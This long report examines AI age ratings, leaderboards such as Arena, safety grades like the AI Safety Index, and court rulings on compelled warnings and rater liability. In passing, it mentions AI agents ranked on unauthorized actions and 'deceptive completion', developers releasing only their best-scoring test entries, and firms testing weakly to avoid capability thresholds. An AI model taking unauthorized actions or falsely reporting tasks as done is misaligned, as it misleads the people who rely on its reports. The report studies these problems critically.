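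Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities, was rated 12+ in Apple's store until 2024, when its rating rose to 17+. In July 2025, xAI added a flirtatious animated companion to its chatbot Grok while Apple's store still listed the app as 12+, and child-safety campaigners objected. In both cases, critics complained that the age rating was wrong for the product, so changing the label's wording would not have addressed their complaint.

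A store's rating can also be correct about what it covers and still leave out what worries parents most, because it mainly describes the content an app may show. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT often omitted a crisis resource from its replies. A question about how often an app shows violent or sexual content would not reveal that omission.

How much an app's age rating restricts access depends on a family's settings. A parent can set an iPhone to block apps rated above a chosen age, and whether an app is rated 13+ or 16+ can then determine whether a 14-year-old can install it. If no parent has turned on the restriction, the rating is mostly advice.

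## What followed when AI grades and leaderboards were published

An independent grade for an AI system has an effect only if someone decides to act on it, unlike an age rating that a phone enforces. Nobody has published a study that isolates the effect of an AI label's wording on downloads, purchases or companies' lists of approved products, and there is almost no evidence on the effect of leaderboard rank.

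Two papers examine data on AI model use or downloads, but neither tests whether a better rank or grade brings more users. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models. Use ranged from none for some models to about 55 million tokens (fragments of words) of prompts a day for the busiest. *Learning From the Best* (2026) looks at which features go with high download counts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Those counts include automated requests from scripts, so a high number may reflect one program fetching the same file repeatedly.

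The most direct evidence comes from *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), which is based on interviews with eight computer science researchers about how they chose AI models. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from other people. Most distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. The sample was tiny and drawn partly from one Canadian university, and a hospital's purchasing team may behave differently. The rankings could also have influenced these researchers indirectly, since the colleagues who advised them may have read a leaderboard.

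In the one documented decision where rank mattered, the Future of Life Institute used leaderboard rankings from April 11, 2026 to help choose which companies to grade in its AI Safety Index. Developers of high-ranking models were therefore more likely to receive a safety grade.

### What "first" means

That leaderboard was Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote.

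Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each AI model has a fixed strength and that the gap between two models' strengths determines how often one beats the other. A model that scores d points more than another has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) chance of winning a decisive vote between them. That chance is 51% for a 7-point lead and 64% for a 100-point lead.

In the week to November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the rankings. With that gap, Carbon would beat Argon in about 51 votes out of 100. IT之家 advises readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties, but its own headline is about another Gemini model taking third place, by a lead of two points.

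Arena gives every model its own rank, with no ties in that column. A separate column shows the "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow. These rows come from a late-2026 version of Arena's text leaderboard that leaves out tied votes:

| Rank | Developer | Score | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1550 ± 13 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1547 ± 7 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1533 ± 8 | 1 to 7 |
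| 4 | Anthropic | 1526 ± 8 | 3 to 11 |
| 7 | Anthropic | 1520 ± 7 | 3 to 14 |
| 8 | Anthropic | 1519 ± 5 | 4 to 13 |

The fourth model can rank no higher than third because its highest plausible score, 1534, is below the lowest plausible scores of the top two, 1537 and 1540. Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, so the leader is tied with the next six models. These include the fourth, even though its plausible score range doesn't overlap with the leader's. Arena therefore uses "tied" loosely, and calling one model "first" is too precise when three models could plausibly hold that position.

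A few votes can also change which model ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, moved one version of GPT-4 past another to the top of an earlier Arena ranking. In both votes, a visitor had preferred a much weaker model's answer to the new leader's.

These near ties could help researchers test whether rank changes behavior. If luck decides which of two similar models ranks first, and that model is then used more on OpenRouter, this would be fairly good evidence that the top spot itself attracts customers. Researchers would have to separate the effect of rank from launch publicity, because many leading models are new.

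### Entering many versions and keeping the best

Developers, at least, act as if leaderboard rank matters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Arena votes and found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased models there anonymously. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. A company could see all the scores, release the best-scoring version and keep the others private.

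Keeping the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats, as in the simulated market for paid evaluation. To show this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

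Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can discard the lower-scoring copy benefits from the noise. With those margins of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

Arena had a better objection to the paper's largest estimate, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions. That number came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose how much the versions differed, and elsewhere the paper gives a gain of only 50 points for 20 versions. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes arrive. Eleven points hardly affects how often a model wins, but on the late-2026 leaderboard it would bring the 18th-place model level with the 10th.

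In its first reply, Arena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this answer disappointing and thought it didn't address the paper's point. The rule doesn't remove the bias, because the developer can decide what to release after seeing the scores.

New votes correct for luck but not for models tuned to win votes. Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025 with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. More votes would only have shown that visitors liked the tuned version. Arena's operators defend tuning in general, and said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that helping models optimize for millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". That is true if people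 vote for what serves them best, but a visitor comparing two answers may be unable to tell which is more accurate or safer, and may choose the friendlier one.

Singh and colleagues have an interest in the dispute, since several of them work for Cohere, which competes on Arena. Still, their main recommendations can be compared with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

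| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's later rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every private test result | Arena gives the results to the developer, which may also withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, within the system's capacity |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from voting |

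Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release. If a model appears on Arena before its official launch and the public version differs, Arena removes the score. These rules would have caught the Maverick substitution, but they still let developers choose among their entries.

Arena now grades risk as well as popularity. Its Alignment Index, announced on October 8, 2026 in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, ranks AI agents on failures such as unauthorized actions and "deceptive completion". Those names are blunt, but customers can't tell from the index's title that it counts failures. The index is too new to show whether customers or developers will respond to it.

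Changes listed in the same log show how much a score can depend on its definition. Until September 30, Arena's "Steerability" score measured whether an agent fixed its mistake after a user corrected it, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In October, Arena replaced "Bash Recovery", which measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, with "Bash Reliability", which measures how rarely commands fail. Many models' standings changed as a result. As with Moody's new scale, the products hadn't changed, but here the new definitions clearly measured something more useful.

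### After an "Unacceptable" rating

The events that followed safety ratings for children's use are easier to trace, though their causes are not. On April 30, 2025, Common Sense Media said in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and similar apps posed unacceptable risks to anyone under 18. By January 2026, Character.AI had stopped offering its chatbots to under-18s, as Common Sense Media had urged.

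The rating may have contributed, but Character.AI had stronger reasons to act. It was facing lawsuits over several teenagers' suicides, and lawmakers had opened investigations into companion chatbots. *'Among the worst we've seen'*, a news report about a later rating, presents the new safeguards as a response to the deaths. The app's age rating had also risen before the "Unacceptable" label existed. Nomi and Replika were in the same announcement, so they would make a useful comparison. If Character.AI, the company facing the lawsuits, was the only one of the three to shut minors out, the lawsuits would be the likelier cause.

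The other cases have similar problems:

| Date of rating | Product and verdict | What makes the label's effect hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2025 | ChatGPT, "High Risk" | OpenAI had already added parental controls, which the rater praised |
| January 27, 2026 | Grok, "not safe for teens" | Its developer, xAI, was already under investigation over explicit AI-generated images of women and children |
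| October 7, 2026 | ChatGPT, "Unacceptable Risk" | OpenAI saw the findings and the verdict together before it changed a help page |

In the October 2025 case, the company made its change before Common Sense Media published the rating. In Grok's case, Common Sense Media (2026) mentioned the investigation, which would have been an obvious alternative explanation for a later restriction on the chatbot's images.

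The word "unacceptable" has been more visible in politics. Common Sense Media urged state legislators to ban companion chatbots for minors, with "unacceptable risks" as its central finding, Pluribus News reported. The group also launched a petition when it published its findings on Meta's chatbot. An evaluative word suits a campaign because it implies that someone should act, whereas a petition about a "Level 5" product would first need an explanation of the scale. But the campaign makes it harder to attribute any later law to the label, because legislators heard from lobbyists and grieving families too.

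Qualifications get lost when others repeat the rating. In its assessment of chatbots for mental-health support, Common Sense Media advised teenagers not to use them "unless significant product modifications are made". The label "Unacceptable" leaves out that condition. CSBA, the school boards association, kept more detail than most, explaining in a blog post that the rating combined the likelihood of harm with its severity. There is little public evidence, though, that any school or regulator has changed its rules because of a rating.

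### Two editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year, so results can be compared over time. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place (D) to fourth (D+), and xAI fell from fourth (D) to seventh (F).

Meta's change in rank makes its improvement look larger than it was. Four companies had a D in the winter, so small differences separated them. The other three got worse grades in the summer, and Meta would have passed xAI even if its own grade had stayed at D.

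Meta published a more detailed safety framework, which reviewers credited. Approaching deadlines for complying with American and European rules explain the new framework better than embarrassment over a grade does, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks at about the same time, and the companies' grades ranged from C+ to D.

Some of xAI's fall reflects changes in the test. The new edition added two indicators, one for serious incidents and one for military use, and the panel gained a member. Reviewers also criticized xAI over reports that Grok had generated sexual images of minors. For the first time since the Index began, xAI did not answer the Institute's survey. A company can lose credit for that alone, because answering is one of the 37 indicators.

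Low grades haven't stopped the leading companies from loosening their promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. They also complained that the companies' thresholds were rarely numerical, a criticism that also appeared in earlier editions.

eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told corporate buyers that the scores were not certifications and that they should ask suppliers for test results, incident procedures and explanations of any weakened commitments. Buyers who follow this advice would give more weight to the suppliers' answers than to the grade, but nobody has measured whether buyers follow it.

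### Words that trigger duties

A developer's own rating can have consequences, as OpenAI's restrictions on Astra showed, whereas a company that gets a D on the Future of Life Institute's Index doesn't have to do anything. This supports attaching duties to labels, but the comparison is uneven because OpenAI wrote its own duties and could avoid any it would find intolerable.

Attaching duties to a label also gives developers a reason to avoid it. Suppose a company must add costly safeguards if its model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 40% when testers simply ask it to, and 60% when they give it better tools and several attempts. Both results are accurate, but only the second triggers the duty, so the company saves money by testing less thoroughly.

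The Index gives some grounds for concern here. Its reviewers criticized xAI for weak efforts to draw out its models' full abilities and for reporting no data on AI research and development. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the Index examined. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the AI system. It would be the most direct test of OpenAI's "High" level in biology, which depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help.

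Companies can also keep the word and weaken its consequences. According to the reviewers, Meta does not disclose its thresholds, and xAI has no procedure for deciding on release when a threshold is crossed. None of this proves that the companies were avoiding a label. Trials with people are slow and expensive, and nobody has a reliable way to turn a test score into a probability of catastrophe, so numerical thresholds are hard to write.

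OpenAI told the Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Safeguards required "before release" would come too late to prevent any harm during that period.

Changing the wording of the trigger could remove part of the incentive to test badly. A company that runs no tests never has to act if the duty begins when it finds that its model "has reached" a level, but has to act immediately if the duty begins when it "cannot rule out" that level. Under the second wording, the company can avoid the duty by testing thoroughly. OpenAI took the second approach with Astra in August 2026. The developer still judges what counts as ruling something out, so the wording works best if someone else can check the tests.

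## Court cases on the words a state may require

OpenAI was free to choose the word "Critical" for its own scale, but a legislature has less freedom to choose the words it requires companies to use. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and companies can invoke it too. When a state orders a company to show a label, judges have to decide what kind of statement the label is, and that decision usually determines whether the law is upheld.

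### Three tests

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. It reasoned that a seller has little constitutional interest in withholding facts from customers, so a state may require a commercial disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial".

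Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out this test and the two stricter ones:

| Test | Statements it covers | What the judge asks | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zauderer | Required commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial | Does the statement reasonably relate to a substantial public interest, without being unjustified or too burdensome? | The law survives |
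| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | Does the law directly advance a substantial interest, and go no further than necessary? | Uncertain |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other speech whose content the state dictates | Does the law serve a compelling interest, and is there no less restrictive way to serve it? | The law fails |

Commercial speech is mainly speech that proposes a sale. In close cases, judges also consider whether the words are an advertisement, whether they refer to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. To get the lenient test, a state must show that its label both is commercial speech and states an undisputed fact.

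Judges also disagree about when Zauderer applies. Many apply it to any factual disclosure about a product, but a minority would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, like the one in Zauderer.

### What counts as uncontroversial

Courts treated most factual disclosures by businesses as easy cases until *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called NIFLA. California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was true, the Supreme Court refused, five to four, to apply Zauderer, because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." After NIFLA, a company can challenge a required statement, even a true one, by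 arguing that people disagree about its subject.

The Court added that it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible." That protects the warnings on cigarette packs, but warnings about chatbots are too new to qualify.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since upheld some required warnings and blocked others. In 2019 it upheld a Berkeley rule that made phone shops warn customers that a phone carried in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. The judges acknowledged a scientific disagreement but saw no "heated political controversy". Later panels blocked cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried and baked food, and for glyphosate, a weedkiller. In the glyphosate case, from 2023, California offered a longer warning, which said that an international cancer agency considered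 the chemical a probable carcinogen and that American regulators didn't. The court blocked that version too, so a warning may be struck down even if it discloses the scientific dispute.

### The Colorado pop-up

A 2024 Colorado law required social media platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state to give users under 18 information about how social media affects brain development and young people's mental and physical health. The information had to have support in peer-reviewed articles or in a research library that the state was setting up.

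The law did not prescribe any wording. A platform could design its own feature, guided by standards from the state's chief information officer, or use a pop-up. The pop-up had to appear after a minor had spent an hour on the platform in a day, or whenever a minor was using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and then at least every 30 minutes. A 15-year-old who scrolled from 8 p.m. to 11 p.m. would have seen it at 9 p.m. and at least four more times. The state could fine a platform up to $20,000 per violation, and each affected user counted as a separate violation.

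NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube, Snap and Reddit, sued. Federal judge Martínez blocked the requirement on November 6, 2025, two months before it was due to take effect (Martínez, 2025, *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

Colorado argued that a platform's whole relationship with its users is commercial, because users trade their attention and data for a service. Martínez looked at the required message instead and concluded that it was not commercial speech. He found that it wasn't an advertisement, that it concerned social media in general rather than a particular product, and that platforms had no economic motive to deliver it, since it would probably discourage minors from using them.

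His point about motive would count against almost any warning, because the more customers a warning drives away, the less commercial it looks. Judges developed these questions for things companies choose to say, such as advertisements, and they fit poorly when a law supplies the message. A legislature could more easily address the point about particular products, because a warning about one chatbot's test results would plainly refer to a product.

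Because Martínez had decided that the message wasn't commercial, Zauderer didn't apply, and he didn't have to rule on whether the message was factual and uncontroversial. He left little doubt that he thought it wasn't, however. He described it as an opinion on a matter of social, political and scientific concern, and as "Colorado's belief" that heavy use may be risky.

Applying strict scrutiny, Martínez accepted that protecting children's health is a compelling interest, but found that Colorado could have encouraged platforms to inform minors voluntarily or informed them itself, as it already did through the research library. The state replied that lessons in school can't replace a notice at the moment of use. Martínez answered that Colorado had given no evidence for this, and that a small gain in effectiveness would not justify compelling speech anyway. The flattery experiment by Ibrahim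 and colleagues would not have helped the state much, because its warnings appeared at the moment of use but had no clear influence on what people thought they should do.

Martínez objected to the platforms having to speak on the subject at all, even though they could choose their own words. The law would still have failed if a platform had picked the mildest sentence that a peer-reviewed article supported. A legislature therefore can't fix this problem by softening the wording alone.

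Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit. In its opening brief, the state described the law as part of a tradition of measures "designed to ensure that commercial speech is accurate" (quoted in MediaPost's *Colorado Urges Court To Reinstate Social Media Warnings*). Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief in support. But Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice from WLF, a legal foundation that had filed a brief against the law. The Tenth Circuit will not rule on this injunction, so other judges may be persuaded by Martínez's reasoning but don't have to follow it.

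### Warnings on pornographic sites

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, took a different approach in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2024). A Texas law required pornographic websites to show health warnings on their landing pages and each page after that. One warning claimed that pornography "is proven to harm human brain development." The court treated the warnings as commercial speech. It compared a site's landing page to the entrance of a strip club, which it called "commercial activity with a speech element."

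Martínez found the Texas case different because social media platforms select and arrange what each user sees, which the Supreme Court regards as expression. He read the Fifth Circuit as treating any educational content on a pornographic site as incidental to a sale.

Despite the difference between the two courts, the Fifth Circuit also left the Texas warnings blocked, because it decided that their health claims were too disputed for Zauderer to apply. In the same month it upheld new picture warnings for cigarette packs, whose claims about disease nobody could seriously dispute. In that court, a state can probably require a commercial warning if the science is settled.

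It is unclear how either approach would apply to a chatbot. A $20 monthly subscription looks more like a sale than a free social media feed does, which favors the state. Developers can answer that a chatbot produces expression, much as a feed does, and that a required sentence about its effects on the mind is an opinion about that expression.

### Minnesota, California and New York

Minnesota's law requires a mental health warning every time someone opens a social media platform, not only when a minor has used it for an hour. NetChoice called the subject "highly controversial" in an amended complaint quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026). That description would help keep the law outside Zauderer, which applies a more lenient standard to factual, uncontroversial disclosures. Hoggard (2026) reported in *Minnesota social media warning label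 law blocked* that the law was on hold on July 1, 2026. Two weeks later, the state's attorney general was still urging the judge to refuse an injunction, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Battles Big Tech Over Warning Labels For Social Media* (2026).

California's AB 56, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, prescribes the exact wording of a warning for minors. It says the Surgeon General "has warned" that social media is associated with significant mental health harms and has not been proven safe for young users. That is literally true, because the Surgeon General did say this, but it may not be enough for a court. California's glyphosate warning also reported an official body's conclusion, and the Ninth Circuit, which would hear an appeal, still considered the dispute over the conclusion itself. NetChoice has sued over California's labels too.

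NetChoice filed the newest challenge on November 13, 2026, against a New York law aimed at platforms with features the state considers addictive. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, called the required messages "state-scripted". The complaint relies on the Colorado injunction, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. If the New York judge rejects Martínez's reasoning, an appeal could give the states the appellate ruling that Colorado gave up the chance to get.

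### Laws about AI itself

The leading case on AI concerns a required description rather than a warning. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued as the law took effect at the start of 2026.

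On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block California's training data disclosure law. He faulted the company for "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he also saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" for xAI, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

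According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare AI models. He was inclined to think them factual and uncontroversial, but he did not apply the more lenient Zauderer test because the law wasn't correcting misleading advertisements. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found it too early to say whether California had demanded more than it needed.

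The law remains in force while xAI appeals. The company asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse Bernal's ruling, and the court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Supporters of the law want the appeals court to use Zauderer. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to an "ingredient label". It also argued that the usual definition of commercial speech suits voluntary advertising but works badly for legally required disclosures, which is the difficulty with Martínez's question about motive. The brief cites the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, in which people used accuracy scores to avoid poor AI systems. The experiment is good evidence for publishing test results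 but weaker evidence for AB 2013, because a list of data sources doesn't tell a customer how well the model performs.

A law that made developers rate their own products' risks would be harder to defend. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online services report the risks their products posed to children, because it made businesses "opine" on harm. The court also blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handle subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that a state could make a company disclose policies it already had. A law that made AI developers publish safety grades they had already given their own models would therefore probably be easier to defend than one that made them produce the grades.

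California's companion chatbot act requires two statements that judges might treat quite differently. The first tells users that the chatbot is not human, and an operator must include it if a reasonable person could be misled about that. The statement is true and undisputed, and it corrects a possible deception, so it fits even the narrowest reading of Zauderer. No court appears to have ruled on this requirement.

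The act's other statement, that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", is harder to classify. A company could argue that the state is making it judge its own product. But the statement is hedged so heavily that few companies could dispute it in good faith. That hedging is probably its best legal defense, though it also makes the statement nearly useless to parents.

### Accurate labels or harmless ones

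Defenders of the American rule worry about who would write the labels without it. NetChoice argued on appeal that if Colorado can make YouTube tell teenagers that it may harm them, another state could make a bookshop do the same, and compared the law to compulsory warnings before films and on book jackets, according to MLex's *NetChoice says Colorado should deliver own message on social media risks* (2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, and its allies also objected, calling Colorado's message "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). A state government that disliked a developer's politics could likewise order it to label its chatbot biased.

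The rule also blocks real exaggeration. California's standard warning would have described glyphosate as known to cause cancer, when the agency whose finding it relied on had concluded only that it probably did. A factual label can still be effective. In Bushman's cheese experiment, stating the fat content made students want the product less, but adding the Surgeon General's warning canceled the effect.

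Critics reply that an industry can manufacture controversy, as cigarette companies did by disputing the link between smoking and cancer for decades. Courts look for a good-faith dispute, which should exclude doubt that a company has paid for, but a judge who must rule before trial has little time to tell the difference. The rule also favors new products such as companion chatbots, whose harms nobody has studied for long, and many of today's teenagers will be adults before researchers agree on how these chatbots affect teenagers.

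The critics can also point out that Bernal let a requirement to list training data stand, while Martínez blocked a health warning. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are informally distinguishing disclosures that suggest a product is harmful from those that only describe how it works. If so, states will find it easiest to require notices such as "This chatbot is AI", which had no detectable effect on users in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

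The critics are right about the incentive, but the rule doesn't exclude every fact that puts customers off. Besides the cigarette warnings, a federal appeals court upheld New York City's requirement for calorie counts on menus in 2009, though restaurants would rather not print high counts. A state could try the same with chatbots by requiring each developer to publish how often its product names a crisis resource when psychiatrists think a teenager needs one. The Youth AI Safety Institute's figure for ChatGPT was 74%. A developer would object that the choice of prompts and psychiatrists builds in the state's opinion, so the test would need wide acceptance among experts.

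Such a label would be accurate, but a parent might still take 74% for a decent score. The state could probably not make the developer add that it is too low, since that is a judgment. The American rule is most likely to make a risk look acceptable in cases like this, where the state can require the number but would find it hard to require a sentence explaining how bad the number is. Private raters can supply that sentence, but nothing obliges the developer to show it.

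### Europe without the rule

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and the freedom to run a business, and judges ask whether a restriction on either is proportionate to its aim. European courts have no special category for factual and uncontroversial statements. EU law requires cigarette packs to carry the warning "Smoking kills" or "Smoking kills – quit now", and picture warnings must cover 65% of the front and back. By contrast, a federal appeals court in Washington blocked a set of American picture warnings in 2012, partly because they included the phone number 1-800-QUIT-NOW, which the judges didn't accept as purely factual.

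The EU can also ban accurate words that mislead. Its tobacco law forbids packs from suggesting that one product is less harmful than another, and in 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ban even for claims that are factually correct. The ban therefore covers the name "light" on cigarettes, even though it described a real measurement. The drawback is a weaker check on legislators, who can require a warning based on contested evidence if judges find the measure proportionate.

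Lawmakers have so far used this freedom mostly to require neutral wording about AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It will also require organizations that use high-risk systems in decisions about people to tell them so, which means the public may see the words "high-risk". But lawmakers did not add a warning about flattery, emotional dependence or missed crises, although no equivalent of Zauderer prevented them, so American constitutional law can't be the only reason chatbots carry such mild notices.

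## Court cases and statutes on liability for a label's words

Private labels can lead to disputes that constitutional limits on state-required warnings don't settle. A developer may sue a rater over a harsh label. After an injury, a family's lawyers may cite the same label against the developer, or against the school, bank or hospital that deployed the system.

### Raters: fact or opinion

American courts generally let companies sue over false statements of fact but not over opinions. The most useful ruling for raters concerns labels one security company put on another's software.

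Malwarebytes and Enigma both sell programs that remove harmful software. In October 2016 Malwarebytes adopted tougher criteria, and its program began quarantining two Enigma products and labeling them "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs". Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' program, and Malwarebytes then blocked Enigma's website with the message "Malicious Website Blocked". Enigma sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law against false commercial claims.

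A district judge dismissed Enigma Software's suit against Malwarebytes because he considered all the labels opinions. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that decision by two votes to one. The majority asked whether each label was a "specific and measurable claim" that someone could prove false. It decided that "malicious" and "threat" were, because a security company's customers would take them to mean malware, and experts can investigate whether software was written to damage or break into a computer. It found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a factual claim.

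Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting, pointed out that the federal standards agency's glossary has at least 20 definitions of "threat". He warned that security companies would now risk a lawsuit whenever a court might disagree with a classification.

Both sides relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Ariix*, about a guide to nutritional supplements. The guide gave products up to five stars and awarded some manufacturers a "Medal of Achievement". The court treated the stars as opinion because choosing the criteria was subjective, but it treated the medal as fact because a manufacturer qualified by meeting two conditions that anyone could check.

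For AI ratings, this distinction protects vague labels more than mild ones. AILuminate's "Good" is mild, but a formula determines it, so a developer could try to prove that its chatbot belonged in another range. "Unacceptable Risk" is much harsher, but the Youth AI Safety Institute describes its ratings as its researchers' judgment, which makes them more like star ratings. A percentage is the easiest claim to check, but a rater with good records faces little risk of liability for publishing one, since truth is a defense.

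A harsh opinion can still lead to a lawsuit if the facts beside it are in doubt. In 1988 Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "Not Acceptable" and wrote that it "easily rolls over in turns". Suzuki sued in 1996, alleging that the testers had changed the course until the vehicle tipped. Suzuki had to show that Consumers Union knew its claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was, a standard called actual malice. The Ninth Circuit found enough evidence for a trial. The parties settled in 2004 without payment, and Consumers Union clarified that its claim did not refer to routine driving. The lawsuit was mainly about the test and the sentence describing it, so a softer rating would not have prevented the dispute.

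In June 2024 Judge Edward Davila rejected Malwarebytes' third attempt to dismiss Enigma's false-advertising suit (MLex, *Malwarebytes fails to get US false-advertising suit by rival Enigma dismissed*, 2024). The case has not established that Malwarebytes' labels were false. Davila called it a "close question" whether they were advertising (quoted in Goldman, *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*). The labels appeared during a free trial, beside buttons inviting users to upgrade. Goldman expects most security companies to stop flagging competitors, even when a warning is justified. An AI rater that sells its own safety product would face a similar risk, while a nonprofit with nothing to sell is harder to sue under the Lanham Act.

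### How "spyware" became "potentially unwanted program"

The vague term that survived in the Enigma case, "potentially unwanted program" (PUP), began as a compromise. Makers of advertising software objected when security companies grouped their programs with spyware, since users had accepted a download agreement. The security company McAfee responded with a "softer, less malicious-sounding term", according to Malwarebytes' *How To Avoid PUPs*. TechTerms' *PUP* (2011) gives the same origin and notes that people often consider the term a euphemism. Unlike a virus, these programs are installed with the user's consent, though few people read the agreements.

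Legal threats were common at the time. Edelman's *Threats Against Spyware Detectors, Removers, and Critics* lists 14 lawsuits and about 30 other demands, some of which led to changes in wording. Gator, an advertising company later renamed Claria, sued PC Pitstop in 2003 for calling its product spyware. After a settlement, PC Pitstop dropped the word but still helped people remove the program, according to Network Computing's *How To Protect Your Network's PCs*. In 2005 McAfee acknowledged that Claria was "not malicious" but kept detecting its software as adware.

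Other companies resisted, including Computer Associates, which temporarily removed Claria from its detection database but then restored it and added "spyware" to entries that had said only "adware". But a small site called Webdefenders withdrew an article because it couldn't afford to defend its findings, which it said were correct.

Edelman's list can't show how often threats worked because it leaves out companies that changed a label without giving a reason. It probably misses many cases where companies quietly softened their labels. Network Computing describes some of this process at Trend Micro, another security company, where researchers had to coordinate with the legal department before adding a program to a detection database.

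Rapoza (2005), in *Spyware Fracas Heats Up*, doubted that a new name would help the advertising companies for long. He joked that if security programs said "super-keen-ware", people would eventually react to it as they did to "spyware". He argued that corporate administrators don't care what a program is called if they can find and remove it. Home users depended more on the name, and Rapoza complained that the major antivirus companies had stopped flagging some of these programs for them.

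### When "only an opinion" was not enough

Credit-rating agencies have long defended their ratings as opinions, or the "world's shortest editorials" (De Bruyne, 2016, *Liability of credit rating agencies*). After the 2008 financial crisis, several courts rejected this defense.

CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees, put about $1.3 billion into three investment vehicles that had top ratings from credit rating agencies, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars when the vehicles collapsed. In *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014), the California Court of Appeal let CalPERS's suit against the agencies proceed, although their reports had described ratings as subjective views and told investors to do their own research. CalPERS had evidence that the agencies helped design the vehicles, whose contents were confidential, and often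 earned their full fee only if the sale went ahead. The court therefore treated the ratings as claims by insiders about the vehicles' current condition. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the agencies had been negligent.

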